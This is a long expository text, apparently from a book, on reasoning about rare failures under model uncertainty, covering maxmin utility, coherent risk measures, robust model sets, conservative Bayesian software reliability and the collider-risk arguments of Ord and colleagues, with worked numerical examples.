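### Bets on an urn with an unknown mix

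Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to back. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this preference. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red must think the chance of red in the second is below one half, and if they also prefer it when betting on black, they must think the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to 1.

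In 1989 two economic theorists, Gilboa and Schmeidler, published a rule that fits this behaviour in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. The player has a set C of priors instead of one, and values an act f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

If C contains every chance of red from 40% to 60%, and utility equals money, a bet on either colour in the second urn is worth $40. The same bet on the first urn is worth $50.

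Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's choices. The standard conditions are that the person can rank any two acts, that the rankings are consistent and have no sudden jumps, and that an act that turns out at least as well in every state of the world ranks at least as high. The two distinctive conditions concern mixtures of acts. Under certainty-independence, mixing two acts with the same sure payment, in the same proportion, never reverses their ranking. Under uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two acts likes any mixture of them at least as much. For example, a player who flips a fair coin to choose a colour wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so mixing the two bets removes the uncertainty about the odds.

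Anyone whose choices meet these conditions acts as if judging each option by its lowest expected utility over some set of priors. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. But it describes the person's preferences, and the proof doesn't show that it contains the true probability.

Gilboa, Schmeidler and two co-authors later defended the rule in *Objective and Subjective Rationality*. In their terms, it is objectively rational to choose act f over act g if f has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in the set. That standard leaves many pairs of acts unranked. It is subjectively rational to choose f if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as g's, which ranks every pair. Someone who has to decide before the evidence is conclusive needs a rule that ranks every pair, though it doesn't have to be this one.

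### Coherent measures of risk

The same formula appeared in finance ten years later. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. If the measure is the capital a bank needs to hold against a position, they are:

- A position that never does worse than another needs no more capital.
- Adding a dollar of cash to a position lowers the capital it needs by a dollar.
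- Doubling a position doubles the capital.
- Two positions together need no more capital than they need separately.

A measure with all four properties is coherent. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, every coherent measure can be written as a worst-case average loss over some set C of probability models:

ρ(X) = max over P in C of E_P[loss on X].

This formula has the fourth property because, under any one model, the average loss on two positions together is the sum of their separate averages, and neither average can exceed its own maximum over the set. The converse is harder to prove. The proof treats the positions that need no extra capital as a convex region and shows that the flat surfaces bounding the region correspond to probability models. Gilboa and Schmeidler had used a similar geometric argument. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer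 and Weber, 2015) surveys the connections between the two theories.

Expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of cases is coherent, and its set contains every model that gives each outcome at most 40 (1/0.025) times its original probability. For the trade with a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million, the worst such model raises that chance to 36%, so the average loss is $36 million.

VaR is not coherent, so it is not the worst-case average loss over any set of models. If it were, the zero VaR of each such trade would mean that every model in the set gave the loss a probability of zero. Two independent trades together would then also have a VaR of zero, but their VaR is $100 million.

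The theorem also covers failure probabilities. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a success as a loss of 0, the average loss is the pfd, so the highest pfd over a set of plausible models is a coherent measure of risk.

The doubling property is the easiest of the four to dispute. A bank with a large holding of a thinly traded share may lose more than twice as much as one with half the holding, because its own sales push the price down. Dropping this property gives a more general formula, which subtracts a penalty from each model's average loss, with larger penalties for less plausible models.

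### Three ways to draw the set

The simplest set is a list of rival models, like the three for the protection system. Adding mixtures of the listed models doesn't change the worst case, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The analyst can identify which model produced the worst figure and argue about whether that model is credible.

A second method, the probability box, bounds a distribution without naming any models. The box is an upper and a lower curve for the probability that a quantity exceeds each possible value, and the set contains every distribution whose curve lies between them. If the engineer with the 15-tonne beam knows only that the standard deviation of the peak load is between 1.75 and 3.5 tonnes, the box puts the yearly chance of an overload between about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 44. Engineers can also build a box from just an average and a standard deviation,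 much as Stahl did when he defended the multiplier of three.

Boxes built directly from data give loose bounds in the tail. With 1,000 observations, a standard 95% band extends about 4 percentage points on each side of the observed curve, so its upper bound on the probability of exceeding a loss is never much below 4%, even for a loss larger than all 1,000 observations. For a single threshold chosen in advance, if no observation exceeded it, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3%. The band is wider because it has to hold at every threshold at once.

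The third method starts from a reference model and includes every model within a stated distance of it. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, two macroeconomists, brought this approach into economics from control engineering. Researchers who study planning and logistics use it in distributionally robust optimisation, where they look for the design or portfolio that performs best under the worst model in the set. A common choice of distance is relative entropy,

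R(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes x of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q is the reference and P is a rival. It is zero only if the two models are identical. If P is true, it is also the average amount that each observation adds to the logarithm of the odds in favour of P over Q.

### A small doubt about one in a million

Suppose the reference model gives a protection system a pfd of 1 in a million, and the assessor admits every model within a relative entropy of 0.01. If the reference pfd is q and the rival's is p, the closest rival with that pfd is at a distance of

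p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The largest p that keeps this at or below 0.01 is about 0.0016. At that value the first term is 0.0116 and the second is −0.0016, which sum to 0.01. A doubt of 0.01 therefore raises the pfd from 1 in a million to about 1,600 in a million.

The same doubt has little effect on common events.

| Reference probability | Worst case at a radius of 0.01 | Increase |
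|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 1.5 times |
| 0.001 | 0.0082 | 8 times |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016 | 1,600 times |
| 0.000000001 | 0.0008 | 800,000 times |

This is because relative entropy weights the logarithm of each probability ratio by the rival model's own probability. Multiplying the failure probability by 1,600 gives a logarithm of only 7.4, which is then weighted by the 0.16% of demands that fail under the rival model. The two models almost agree on all other demands, so the worst-case model looks like the reference in ordinary operation.

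The reference pfd also has little influence on the bound. Reducing it a thousandfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, only halves the worst case. An engineer would gain more from evidence for a smaller radius than from a better reference estimate.

At 0.01 per observation, about 460 demands would, on average, raise the odds in favour of such a rival a hundredfold. But the evidence arrives unevenly, because each successful demand very slightly favours the reference, while a single failure favours the rival by 1,600 to 1. If the rival is correct, there is only about an even chance of seeing a failure in 460 demands, and the tester needs about 1,900 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

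| Radius | Worst-case pfd | Demands for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 1,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.00023 | 13,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000038 | 79,000 |

If none of those 1,900 demands produces a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence bound of 1.6 in 1,000, the same as the worst case. The assessor could therefore have claimed that figure from the tests without any reference model. To claim 1 in a million, the assessor would need either millions of tests or good reasons to use a radius far smaller than 0.01.

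Losses with no upper limit cause a further difficulty, because a rival model can make them larger as well as more frequent. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, show that a small-radius set contains models with the same kinds of tail as a large-radius one. For example, if a heavy-tailed rival is at a distance of 5 from the reference, a blend of 0.2% rival and 99.8% reference is at a distance of at most 0.01. Above a high enough threshold, almost all the losses in the blend come from the rival.

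Insurers often model claim sizes with a lognormal distribution. Every relative-entropy set around a lognormal, however small its radius, contains models with an infinite average loss. Polynomial divergences, the other standard family of distances, have the opposite problem, because sets built with them around a lognormal exclude every model with a power-law tail. The worst-case average can therefore be modest or infinite depending on the choice of distance, a technical detail that few users of the result would know about. Kruse and colleagues built an intermediate family of distances to avoid both extremes.

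Another option is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one model into another. Suppose that under the reference model, the chance of an insurance claim above x million dollars is 1/x³, so a claim above $100 million has a probability of 1 in a million. With a radius of $100,000, the worst case is about 1.2 in 1,000. The worst-case model turns the largest 0.12% of claims, those above about $9.5 million, into claims just above $100 million. If the reference tail is 1/x⁴ instead, claims above $100 million are a hundred times rarer, but the worst case only falls to about 1.1 in 1,000. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke prove in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) that far out in the tail, this worst case depends on the radius and the way of measuring distance, not on how quickly the reference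 tail falls.

### Known risks with unknown dependence

A bank may understand each of its risks well but know little about how they move together. The set then contains every joint distribution that agrees with the known distribution of each risk (its marginal distribution). The worst-case probability that two protection channels both fail is the Fréchet limit. The worst-case VaR of a sum of losses is harder to find. *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) summarised the known bounds and introduced an algorithm for computing them for large portfolios.

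The table shows the size of the effect for eight identical risks, each with an average loss of $1 million. In the first row, losses follow an exponential distribution, which has a fairly light tail. In the second, the chance of a loss above x million dollars is 1/(1 + x)², which is a heavy tail. The figures are 99% VaRs for the total loss, in millions of dollars.

| Distribution of each loss | Independent | All rise and fall together | Worst case |
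|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 16 | 37 | 45 |
| Heavy-tailed | 35 | 72 | 142 |

The worst case is about three times the figure for independent losses with the light tail and four times with the heavy one. It is also higher than the VaR when all eight losses rise and fall together, which many people would assume is the most dangerous arrangement. Adding up the eight separate VaRs gives $72 million for the heavy-tailed risks, about half the true upper bound.

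This happens because VaR ignores how losses vary within the worst 1% of cases. Each exponential loss averages $5.6 million in its own worst 1%, so if these cases coincide for all eight risks, the total in them averages $45 million. If the largest losses also coincide, the total varies widely within that 1%, and its smallest value, the VaR, is only $37 million. If the largest loss on one risk instead coincides with smaller losses on the others, the total can stay close to $45 million throughout, which raises the VaR to nearly $45 million without changing the average loss in the worst 1%.

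Expected shortfall avoids this problem because it is coherent, so the expected shortfall of the total loss can never exceed the sum of the separate losses' expected shortfalls. At the 99% level, that sum is $45 million for the exponential risks and $152 million for the heavy-tailed ones. The expected shortfall of the total equals this sum when all the losses rise and fall together.

### Objections to the worst case

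The set may not contain the true model. Suppose an assessor allows a relative-entropy radius of 0.01 around each of the three models of the protection system, which raises the worst-case pfd from 0.01 to 0.027. If ageing sensors have pushed the true pfd to 0.1, the true model is at a distance of 0.14 from the nearest of the three, well outside the set. And if the reference model gives some failure a probability of zero, every model in which that failure can happen is at an infinite relative-entropy distance, so no radius is large enough to include it, just as no evidence can raise a prior of zero under Bayes' rule. A Wasserstein set can include such models, because it allows probability to move to outcomes that have zero probability in the reference model.

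The size of the set is also a choice, and the bound depends heavily on it. In the one-in-a-million example, cutting the radius tenfold lowers the worst case about sevenfold. A manufacturer who needs a lower number can argue for a smaller radius, much as a bank can choose a VaR model that lowers its capital requirement.

A large set of models can make every system unacceptable. Suppose a regulator uses a radius of 0.01 and requires a worst-case pfd below 1 in 10,000. A system would pass only if its reference pfd were below about 1 in 10⁴⁸. No engineer could justify such a figure, so no protection system could be approved.

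Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule doesn't lead to this deadlock, because it compares the available options instead of testing each against a fixed limit. Leaving a reactor off is also an option, and its worst case might be a winter blackout. If every option looks terrible under some model, the rule still chooses the one whose worst case is least bad. A fixed limit avoids deadlock only if rejecting every option is safe.

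But comparing worst cases can lead to strange choices. Suppose an alternative system has a pfd of 0.009 under all three models. Its worst case is slightly better than the original system's 0.01, so we would select it under this rule. Yet the original is 900 times less likely to fail under the hardware model, which has 90% of the posterior weight. Averaged over the models, the alternative's pfd is about 76 times the original's. Most engineers would choose the original unless they had strong reasons to distrust the weights.

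### Smaller sets, penalties and averages

Data can partly settle how large the set should be. The assessor can keep only the models that give the observed record at least, say, a 1% chance. After the 500 demands without a failure, this rule excludes the software model, and the worst of the three pfds falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The rule excludes a true model less than 1% of the time. If the set contains every possible pfd instead of three, the worst remaining value is the ordinary 99% confidence bound. For sets based on distance from a reference model, Hansen and Sargent similarly recommend choosing a radius at which a statistical test on the available data would still often fail to distinguish the rival model from the reference.

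Data can rule out a model only if they come from the same process as the future failures. For example, successes recorded before the sensors aged don't rule out a model in which the sensors degrade later.

For losses with unknown dependence, Bernard and Vanduffel suggest trusting the fitted model for only part of the data, an approach described in *Risk Aggregation and Diversification* (2023). The analyst uses the model for the observations where it fits the dependence well and allows any dependence in the rest. The bound equals the fitted model's own figure if the first group contains all the data, and the bound of Embrechts and colleagues if it contains none. In between, the range may narrow considerably. The gain is likely to be smaller for extreme losses, where the analyst has least reason to trust the fit.

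Hansen and Sargent also proposed replacing the edge of the set with a penalty. The analyst reduces each model's expected loss by λ times its distance from the reference model, then takes the maximum over all models, so distant models count for less. For a failure that causes a loss L, the worst-case model multiplies the reference odds of failure by e^(L/λ). If the reference pfd is 1 in a million, the worst-case pfd is 1.5 in 10,000 when L/λ is 5, 2.2% when it is 10 and 77% when it is 15. The penalty avoids a sharp cutoff between models that count fully and models that don't count at all, but the analyst still has to choose λ, and the result is even more sensitive to λ than to the radius. Raising L has the same effect as lowering λ, so the method is most pessimistic about the largest losses.

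Every listed model may be wrong. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this case by surrounding "structured" models, which have a scientific or practical rationale, with "unstructured" ones, which exist only to represent ways the structured models might be mistaken. The decision-maker takes the worst case over all of them, with a penalty based on each unstructured model's distance from the nearest structured one. When the penalty is infinite, only the structured models count, and the rule becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a decision-maker who follows this rule neutral towards misspecification. An assessor who takes the worst case over three named models allows for uncertainty about which of them is right, but not for the possibility that all three are wrong.

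That 2020 rule still takes the worst case twice, once over the deviations around each structured model and once over the structured models themselves. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses a more flexible version that separates the two steps, so a decision maker can take the worst case around each model to guard against errors in it, then combine the results with, for example, a weighted average instead.

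For the protection system, this changes both the estimated failure probability and its main source. With a radius of 0.001 around each model, the worst cases are 0.00038 for hardware, 0.00082 for maintenance and 0.0148 for software. Their average, weighted by the posterior, is about 0.00056, which is nearly five times the ordinary average of 0.000118 but far below the overall worst case of 0.0148. The software model contributed about 85% of the ordinary average, whereas about 60% of the new one comes from doubt about the hardware model, which the assessor considers most likely. An engineer using the new figure would therefore check the hardware model's assumptions before looking for software defects. But the calculation depends on the posterior weights, so an assessor who turned to worst cases because nobody could agree on those weights can't use it.

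## Counting doubt about the analysis itself, from 2007

Many safety assessors can't put a weight on every model, but they know too much to simply assume the worst case. They can often defend one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 10,000". At Sizewell B, experts could not agree on the 1 in 10,000 figure, and some of those involved seem to have treated fair confidence in it as grounds for taking 1 in 1,000 as the true pfd.

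After the reactor was licensed, a study group advising the British nuclear regulator discussed how to make such reasoning explicit. British law already required risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and some members suggested that assessors should also be "as confident as reasonably practicable". More than ten years later, nobody had formally adopted the idea. In 2007 researchers at City University London published two papers that treated an assessor's confidence as a probability to calculate with. By 2011 Bishop and colleagues had worked out exactly when the step from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is valid.

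### From a confidence to a failure probability

Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is no higher than y, and will say nothing more. The number x is the assessor's doubt. Many priors fit this one belief. The most pessimistic of them puts all of the confidence on a pfd of exactly y and all of the doubt on a pfd of 1, meaning a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is the average over that prior, so under any prior that fits the belief,

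P(failure on the next demand) ≤ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

The formula treats x and y alike, so the result can't be lower than either of them. In practice, the doubt is usually much the larger of the two. An assessor with 99% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 can claim only about 0.0101. With 99% confidence in 1 in a billion, the claim would still be about 0.01.

To claim 1 in 1,000 from a belief about 1 in 10,000, the doubt must satisfy

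x = (0.001 − 0.0001)/(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0009,

which means 99.91% confidence. The experts at Sizewell are unlikely to have been that sure of the stronger claim.

Bishop and colleagues considered this bound too conservative to be useful by itself. The assessor with three models was also 99% confident in a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, but got an average of only 0.000118 because the remaining 1% of doubt concerned a known kind of defect. Without that knowledge, the bound has to allow for the possibility that the system always fails.

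### What fifty successful demands change

A system that always fails can't pass even one test, so a little evidence helps a great deal. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) keeps the assessor's stated belief fixed and searches for the prior that gives the worst answer after the evidence has come in. For n demands without a failure, Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst prior still has only two points. The confidence sits at y, and the doubt sits at some higher pfd z, which gives

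worst case = [y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx].

The analyst picks the z that makes this as large as possible. The successful demands nearly rule out a high z, and a low z adds little risk, so the worst value lies in between, at roughly 1/n for short runs. The table shows results for an assessor who starts with 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.0005.

| Demands without a failure | Worst place for the doubt (z) | Worst-case failure probability |
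|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.000504 |

Fifty failure-free tests lower the bound from 0.0105 to 0.00057, but this result depends mostly on the assessor's prior confidence of 99%. Without that prior, the same tests support a bound of only 0.058 at 95% confidence. The tests rule out the very bad systems that the assessor had not excluded. If the assessor had been 90% confident, the bound after 50 tests would be 0.0013.

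The bound also never falls below 0.0005, even after a million successful demands. The assessor has said that the pfd is probably below that figure but not how far below, so the worst prior puts all that confidence at 0.0005 itself. Most experts would disagree with that result after a million successes.

One remedy is for the assessor to state another belief, such as 10% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 100,000, which can bring the bound down towards that figure. But the assessor must then estimate a probability at the extreme end of their own beliefs, which people are known to do badly.

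### The chance that the software has no faults

The other remedy is to give some probability to a pfd of exactly zero. Software doesn't wear out, so a program without faults never fails. Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who sees that a system has a simple function, a simple design and some formal proofs of correctness, and concludes that it may have no faults. They think real experts would be more comfortable with that judgement than with claiming that a complex system certainly has faults but almost never fails.

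Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, showed that the probability P that software is fault-free can be enough to bound its probability of failure, without any other prior belief. The worst prior puts the remaining 1 − P on a single pfd, again chosen to maximize the probability of failure on the next demand after n successes. If P is 50%, that maximum is about 0.28/n. After 10,000 successes it is about 0.000028, and it keeps falling as successes continue.

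The gain is clearest for longer predictions. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a program that has run for a year without failing has even odds of surviving another. If the assessor gives it a 50% chance of being fault-free, its worst-case chance of surviving the second year is 83%, and with a 90% chance of being fault-free it is 97%. As the prediction period grows, the worst case falls toward P but never below it.

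A fault-free program is fault-free under every mix of the same demands. A claim that a program is fault-free therefore avoids much of the trouble with operational profiles, provided the new use adds no new kinds of demand.

P is hard to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence. The same organisation may have built a series of similar products that all turned out to be fault-free, or its checks may be known to catch a certain share of all faults. Both have the same problem, because nobody can be sure that an old product has no faults left. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore replace the pfd of zero with one very close to zero, which a long record can support, and do the same calculation.

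They also doubt that experts can supply the number unaided. People who judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make predictions daily and soon learn whether they were right. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns the true pfd of any.

The claim can't be made for some systems, such as driverless cars, which depend on machine learning to do a complex task and can't be expected to have fault-free software. A single failure also disproves the claim, because it shows that the pfd is not zero. An assessor who had no other belief must then assume that the pfd could be close to 1. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, because when a product thought to be free of design faults fails, its owners normally take it out of service and look for the fault.

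The idea might explain how aviation manages without enough testing to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. DO-178C, the successor to the software standard DO-178B, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels listed in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014). The paper suggests that the additional work gives confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime, but perhaps only 1,000 test flights before certification.

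If the software has a 90% chance of being fault-free, those 1,000 flights give at least a 97% chance of no software failure in the next 1,000. As the fleet grows, each safe period supports a prediction for the next, longer one. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping. They presented it as a theory to test, and one experiment they proposed was to ask certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail. Under this theory, early passengers are still at risk if the 90% is too high or if the software is faulty and fails often, so Rushby and colleagues would want evidence about that case too.

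### When more successes lower confidence

All of these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, asked what happens if the assessor is only fairly sure of that. Their model has two unknown numbers, the pfd and the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. When the two are equal, the tests are independent. When every failure is certain to be followed by another, the system either passes every test or fails every test.

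In that extreme case, a system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing all its tests, whether there are ten or ten million.

Suppose an assessor needs to show that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000. Before testing, the assessor is 75% confident that it is no higher than 1 in 100,000, and thinks there is a 5% chance that successes and failures come in clusters. The table shows the lowest confidence the assessor could have that the target is met, given these beliefs.

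| Tests without a failure | Certain that tests are independent | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 98.7% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.996% | 85% |
| 300,000 | nearly 100% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 0.07% |

With the doubt included, confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls towards zero as the clean record grows. A good system with a pfd of 1 in 100,000 would probably fail at least once in 100,000 tests, so it is unlikely to produce a longer clean record. The explanation in which every test has the same outcome fits a clean record of any length, so it gradually becomes the most probable one. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall when the assessor had a smooth prior covering every possible pfd.

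Even a very small doubt can matter. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 companion paper by the same two researchers, includes a case with 100,000 failure-free tests. An assessor who is certain the tests are independent can claim a 99% bound of 0.000047. An assessor with a 0.35% doubt about independence can claim only 0.1, a bound about 2,000 times higher.

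The result is a worst case because it puts all the doubt on the most damaging form of dependence. No sensible engineer would conclude from a million successes that the system is almost certainly bad. But the worst case can be partly true for ordinary reasons. The test generator may never produce the difficult demands, or the oracle may miss failures. In either case, the millionth success adds no evidence beyond the first thousand, and the assessor would do better to check the generator and the oracle than to run more tests. Evidence that the system resets between demands can also reduce the doubt.

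The companion paper describes two situations in which the decline stops. The first is when the system might be fault-free, because the absence of faults would also explain a long clean record. An assessor who starts with a 70% chance of no faults and a 5% doubt about independence ends up with 93% confidence in the worst case. The second is when there are a few isolated failures, which prove that the tests don't all have the same outcome. If the system then succeeds for long enough, confidence can approach 100%, unless the assessor began with strong suspicions of clustering. In the paper's model, each result can depend only on the one before it, and the amount of dependence is fixed, so the model can't represent a software update or a change in the weather.

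### Cautious about one claim, careless about another

Each early CBI result covered a special case. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, gave a general solution for predicting future success. The assessor divides the possible values of the pfd into any number of intervals and gives each interval a probability. After a record of successes and failures, the solution gives the lowest probability that the system will handle the next m demands correctly. The prior that produces this minimum always puts each interval's probability on a single point, so the assessor can find it by solving an equation instead of searching through infinitely many priors.

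By their figures, an assessor who treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally plausible needs 4,602 failure-free demands for a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. The requirement rises to 46,861 if the assessor will defend only three probabilities from that prior: that the pfd is below 1 in a million, that it is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and that it is above 1 in 10,000. The smaller figure depends on the detailed shape of the uniform prior, which many people would choose precisely because they had no evidence.

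Salako and Muhammad also stress that CBI is conservative for a particular claim and set of observations, so an assessor can't reuse the worst prior for a different claim. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of being fault-free and has passed 1,000 tests. For the next demand, the worst assumption is that a faulty program has a pfd of about 0.0013. If the assessor kept that prior for the next 100,000 demands, they would calculate a 78% chance of no failure. The true worst case is 52%, when a faulty program has a pfd of about 0.00005. Such a program adds little risk on the next demand, but it would almost always pass the 1,000 tests and almost certainly fail at some point in the next 100,000 demands.

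A prior that looks pessimistic can therefore be the wrong choice. In Strigini and Povyakalo's example, an assessor treats every pfd above zero as equally plausible if the program is faulty. Before testing, the assessor expects a faulty program to fail half the time. But a handful of successes makes most of those pfds implausible, and the prediction becomes much more optimistic than the worst case.

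### When the argument may be unsound

Assessors of reactor software can at least run tests. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered catastrophes that have never happened and that nobody can test for, where the whole case for safety is a scientific argument. Suppose that a report puts the probability of such a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If A stands for a sound argument and X for the catastrophe, then

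P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in a million to the total probability, a thousand times the report's figure of 1 in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than bad luck.

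An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from inside. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software supplied figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

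### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which smash beams of particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collider could make a small black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. The usual reply is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

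Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, a team of physicists used this reasoning to put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million to keep the risk from a flawed argument within the published bound.

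In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if collisions did destroy planets, anyone studying the question would be on a planet that had been lucky. They corrected for this with data on when planets form, and calculated a risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

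The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was stronger because it had several arguments, each meant to hold if the earlier ones failed. Giddings and Mangano (2008) argued that several theories predict that small black holes evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, black holes would probably also keep their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, yet the Earth has survived. If both arguments fail, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. They gave no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

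Ord and colleagues instead asked how small the doubt would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. The end of the world would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from running the collider, the probability of disaster must be below 1,000/6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If only 1 in 10,000 arguments this good has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to be confident that it was, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final assessment of the collider's safety.

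### The same limit in both fields

The two results are the same formula. Write x for the chance that the argument is unsound, y for the probability it gives if it is sound, and p for the chance of disaster if it is unsound. Ord and colleagues' sum becomes

P(X) = (1 − x)y + xp.

Setting p to 1 turns this into x + y − xy, the bound of Bishop and colleagues. In both cases, the total cannot fall below xp, however small y is. A physicist who lowers an estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10⁴⁰ barely changes the total if there is still a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong.

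Bishop and colleagues assume the worst case, p = 1, so for a report that says 1 in a billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, their bound is 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues judge p to be 1 in 1,000, which gives 1 in a million. The engineers can use the harsher assumption because even one successful test rules out a system that always fails, whereas nobody can run repeated trials on the Earth.

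### Where the doubt comes from, and how to reduce it

The obvious objection is that x is a guess. Ord and colleagues looked for a rough figure in error rates from medicine. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know lives are at stake. These figures show that an error rate of 1 in a billion is not credible. But medicine is a poor guide to how often careful physics arguments fail, and the true rate for arguments about colliders could be several times higher or lower.

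*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such rough numbers. It compares today's warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the Challenger launch, when there were no large statistical trials to draw on either. When doing nothing is also a choice, somebody has to decide with whatever estimates exist. That is a fair reply if the decision would be the same over a wide range of x. At the collider, the decision might change with x, because the acceptable value of p depends directly on it.

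The more serious objection is that p may be far below 1, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. A missed factor of two in a calculation about strangelets doesn't make strangelets dangerous. The original safety argument for the New York collider had a flaw, but when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired it, their bound on the risk was lower than the original one. One case can't settle the value of p, but it suggests that p can be that low. Ord and colleagues accept that p is the hardest number to estimate. They reply that anyone who claims a very small value should have to argue for it, and that the safety reports had not done so.

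Extra uncertainty can raise an estimate of 1 in a billion far more than lower it, because an estimate that low has almost no room to fall. Other critics said that uncertainty could just as easily lower the risk as raise it, which is true of an estimate near the middle of the range. Ord and colleagues also admit that their own paper may be mistaken. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, and that one should take reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance that it is right raises the estimate in their example from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

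If every argument may be flawed, perhaps no action is safe enough, not even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it. This reply works for pencils but helps less when somebody has described a possible mechanism for disaster without good evidence for it, which was roughly the situation with strangelets.

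The best way to reduce doubt about an analysis is to add a separate argument. The gain depends on how independent the arguments are, as it does with a pair of protection channels. Two arguments that rest on the same wrong theory fail together, as some of Knight and Leveson's programs did. The three layers of the CERN case use different physics, though the same two people assembled them. A British defence standard recommended two different lines of argument for the same reason, but gave no guidance on how much confidence the second one adds.

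Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a team of critics try to demonstrate a danger while the assessors try to estimate it. Similarly, British nuclear safety principles have since 2006 required an independent team to check the finished software and how it was made.

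## Bounding the harm from an AI agent's next action, from 2024

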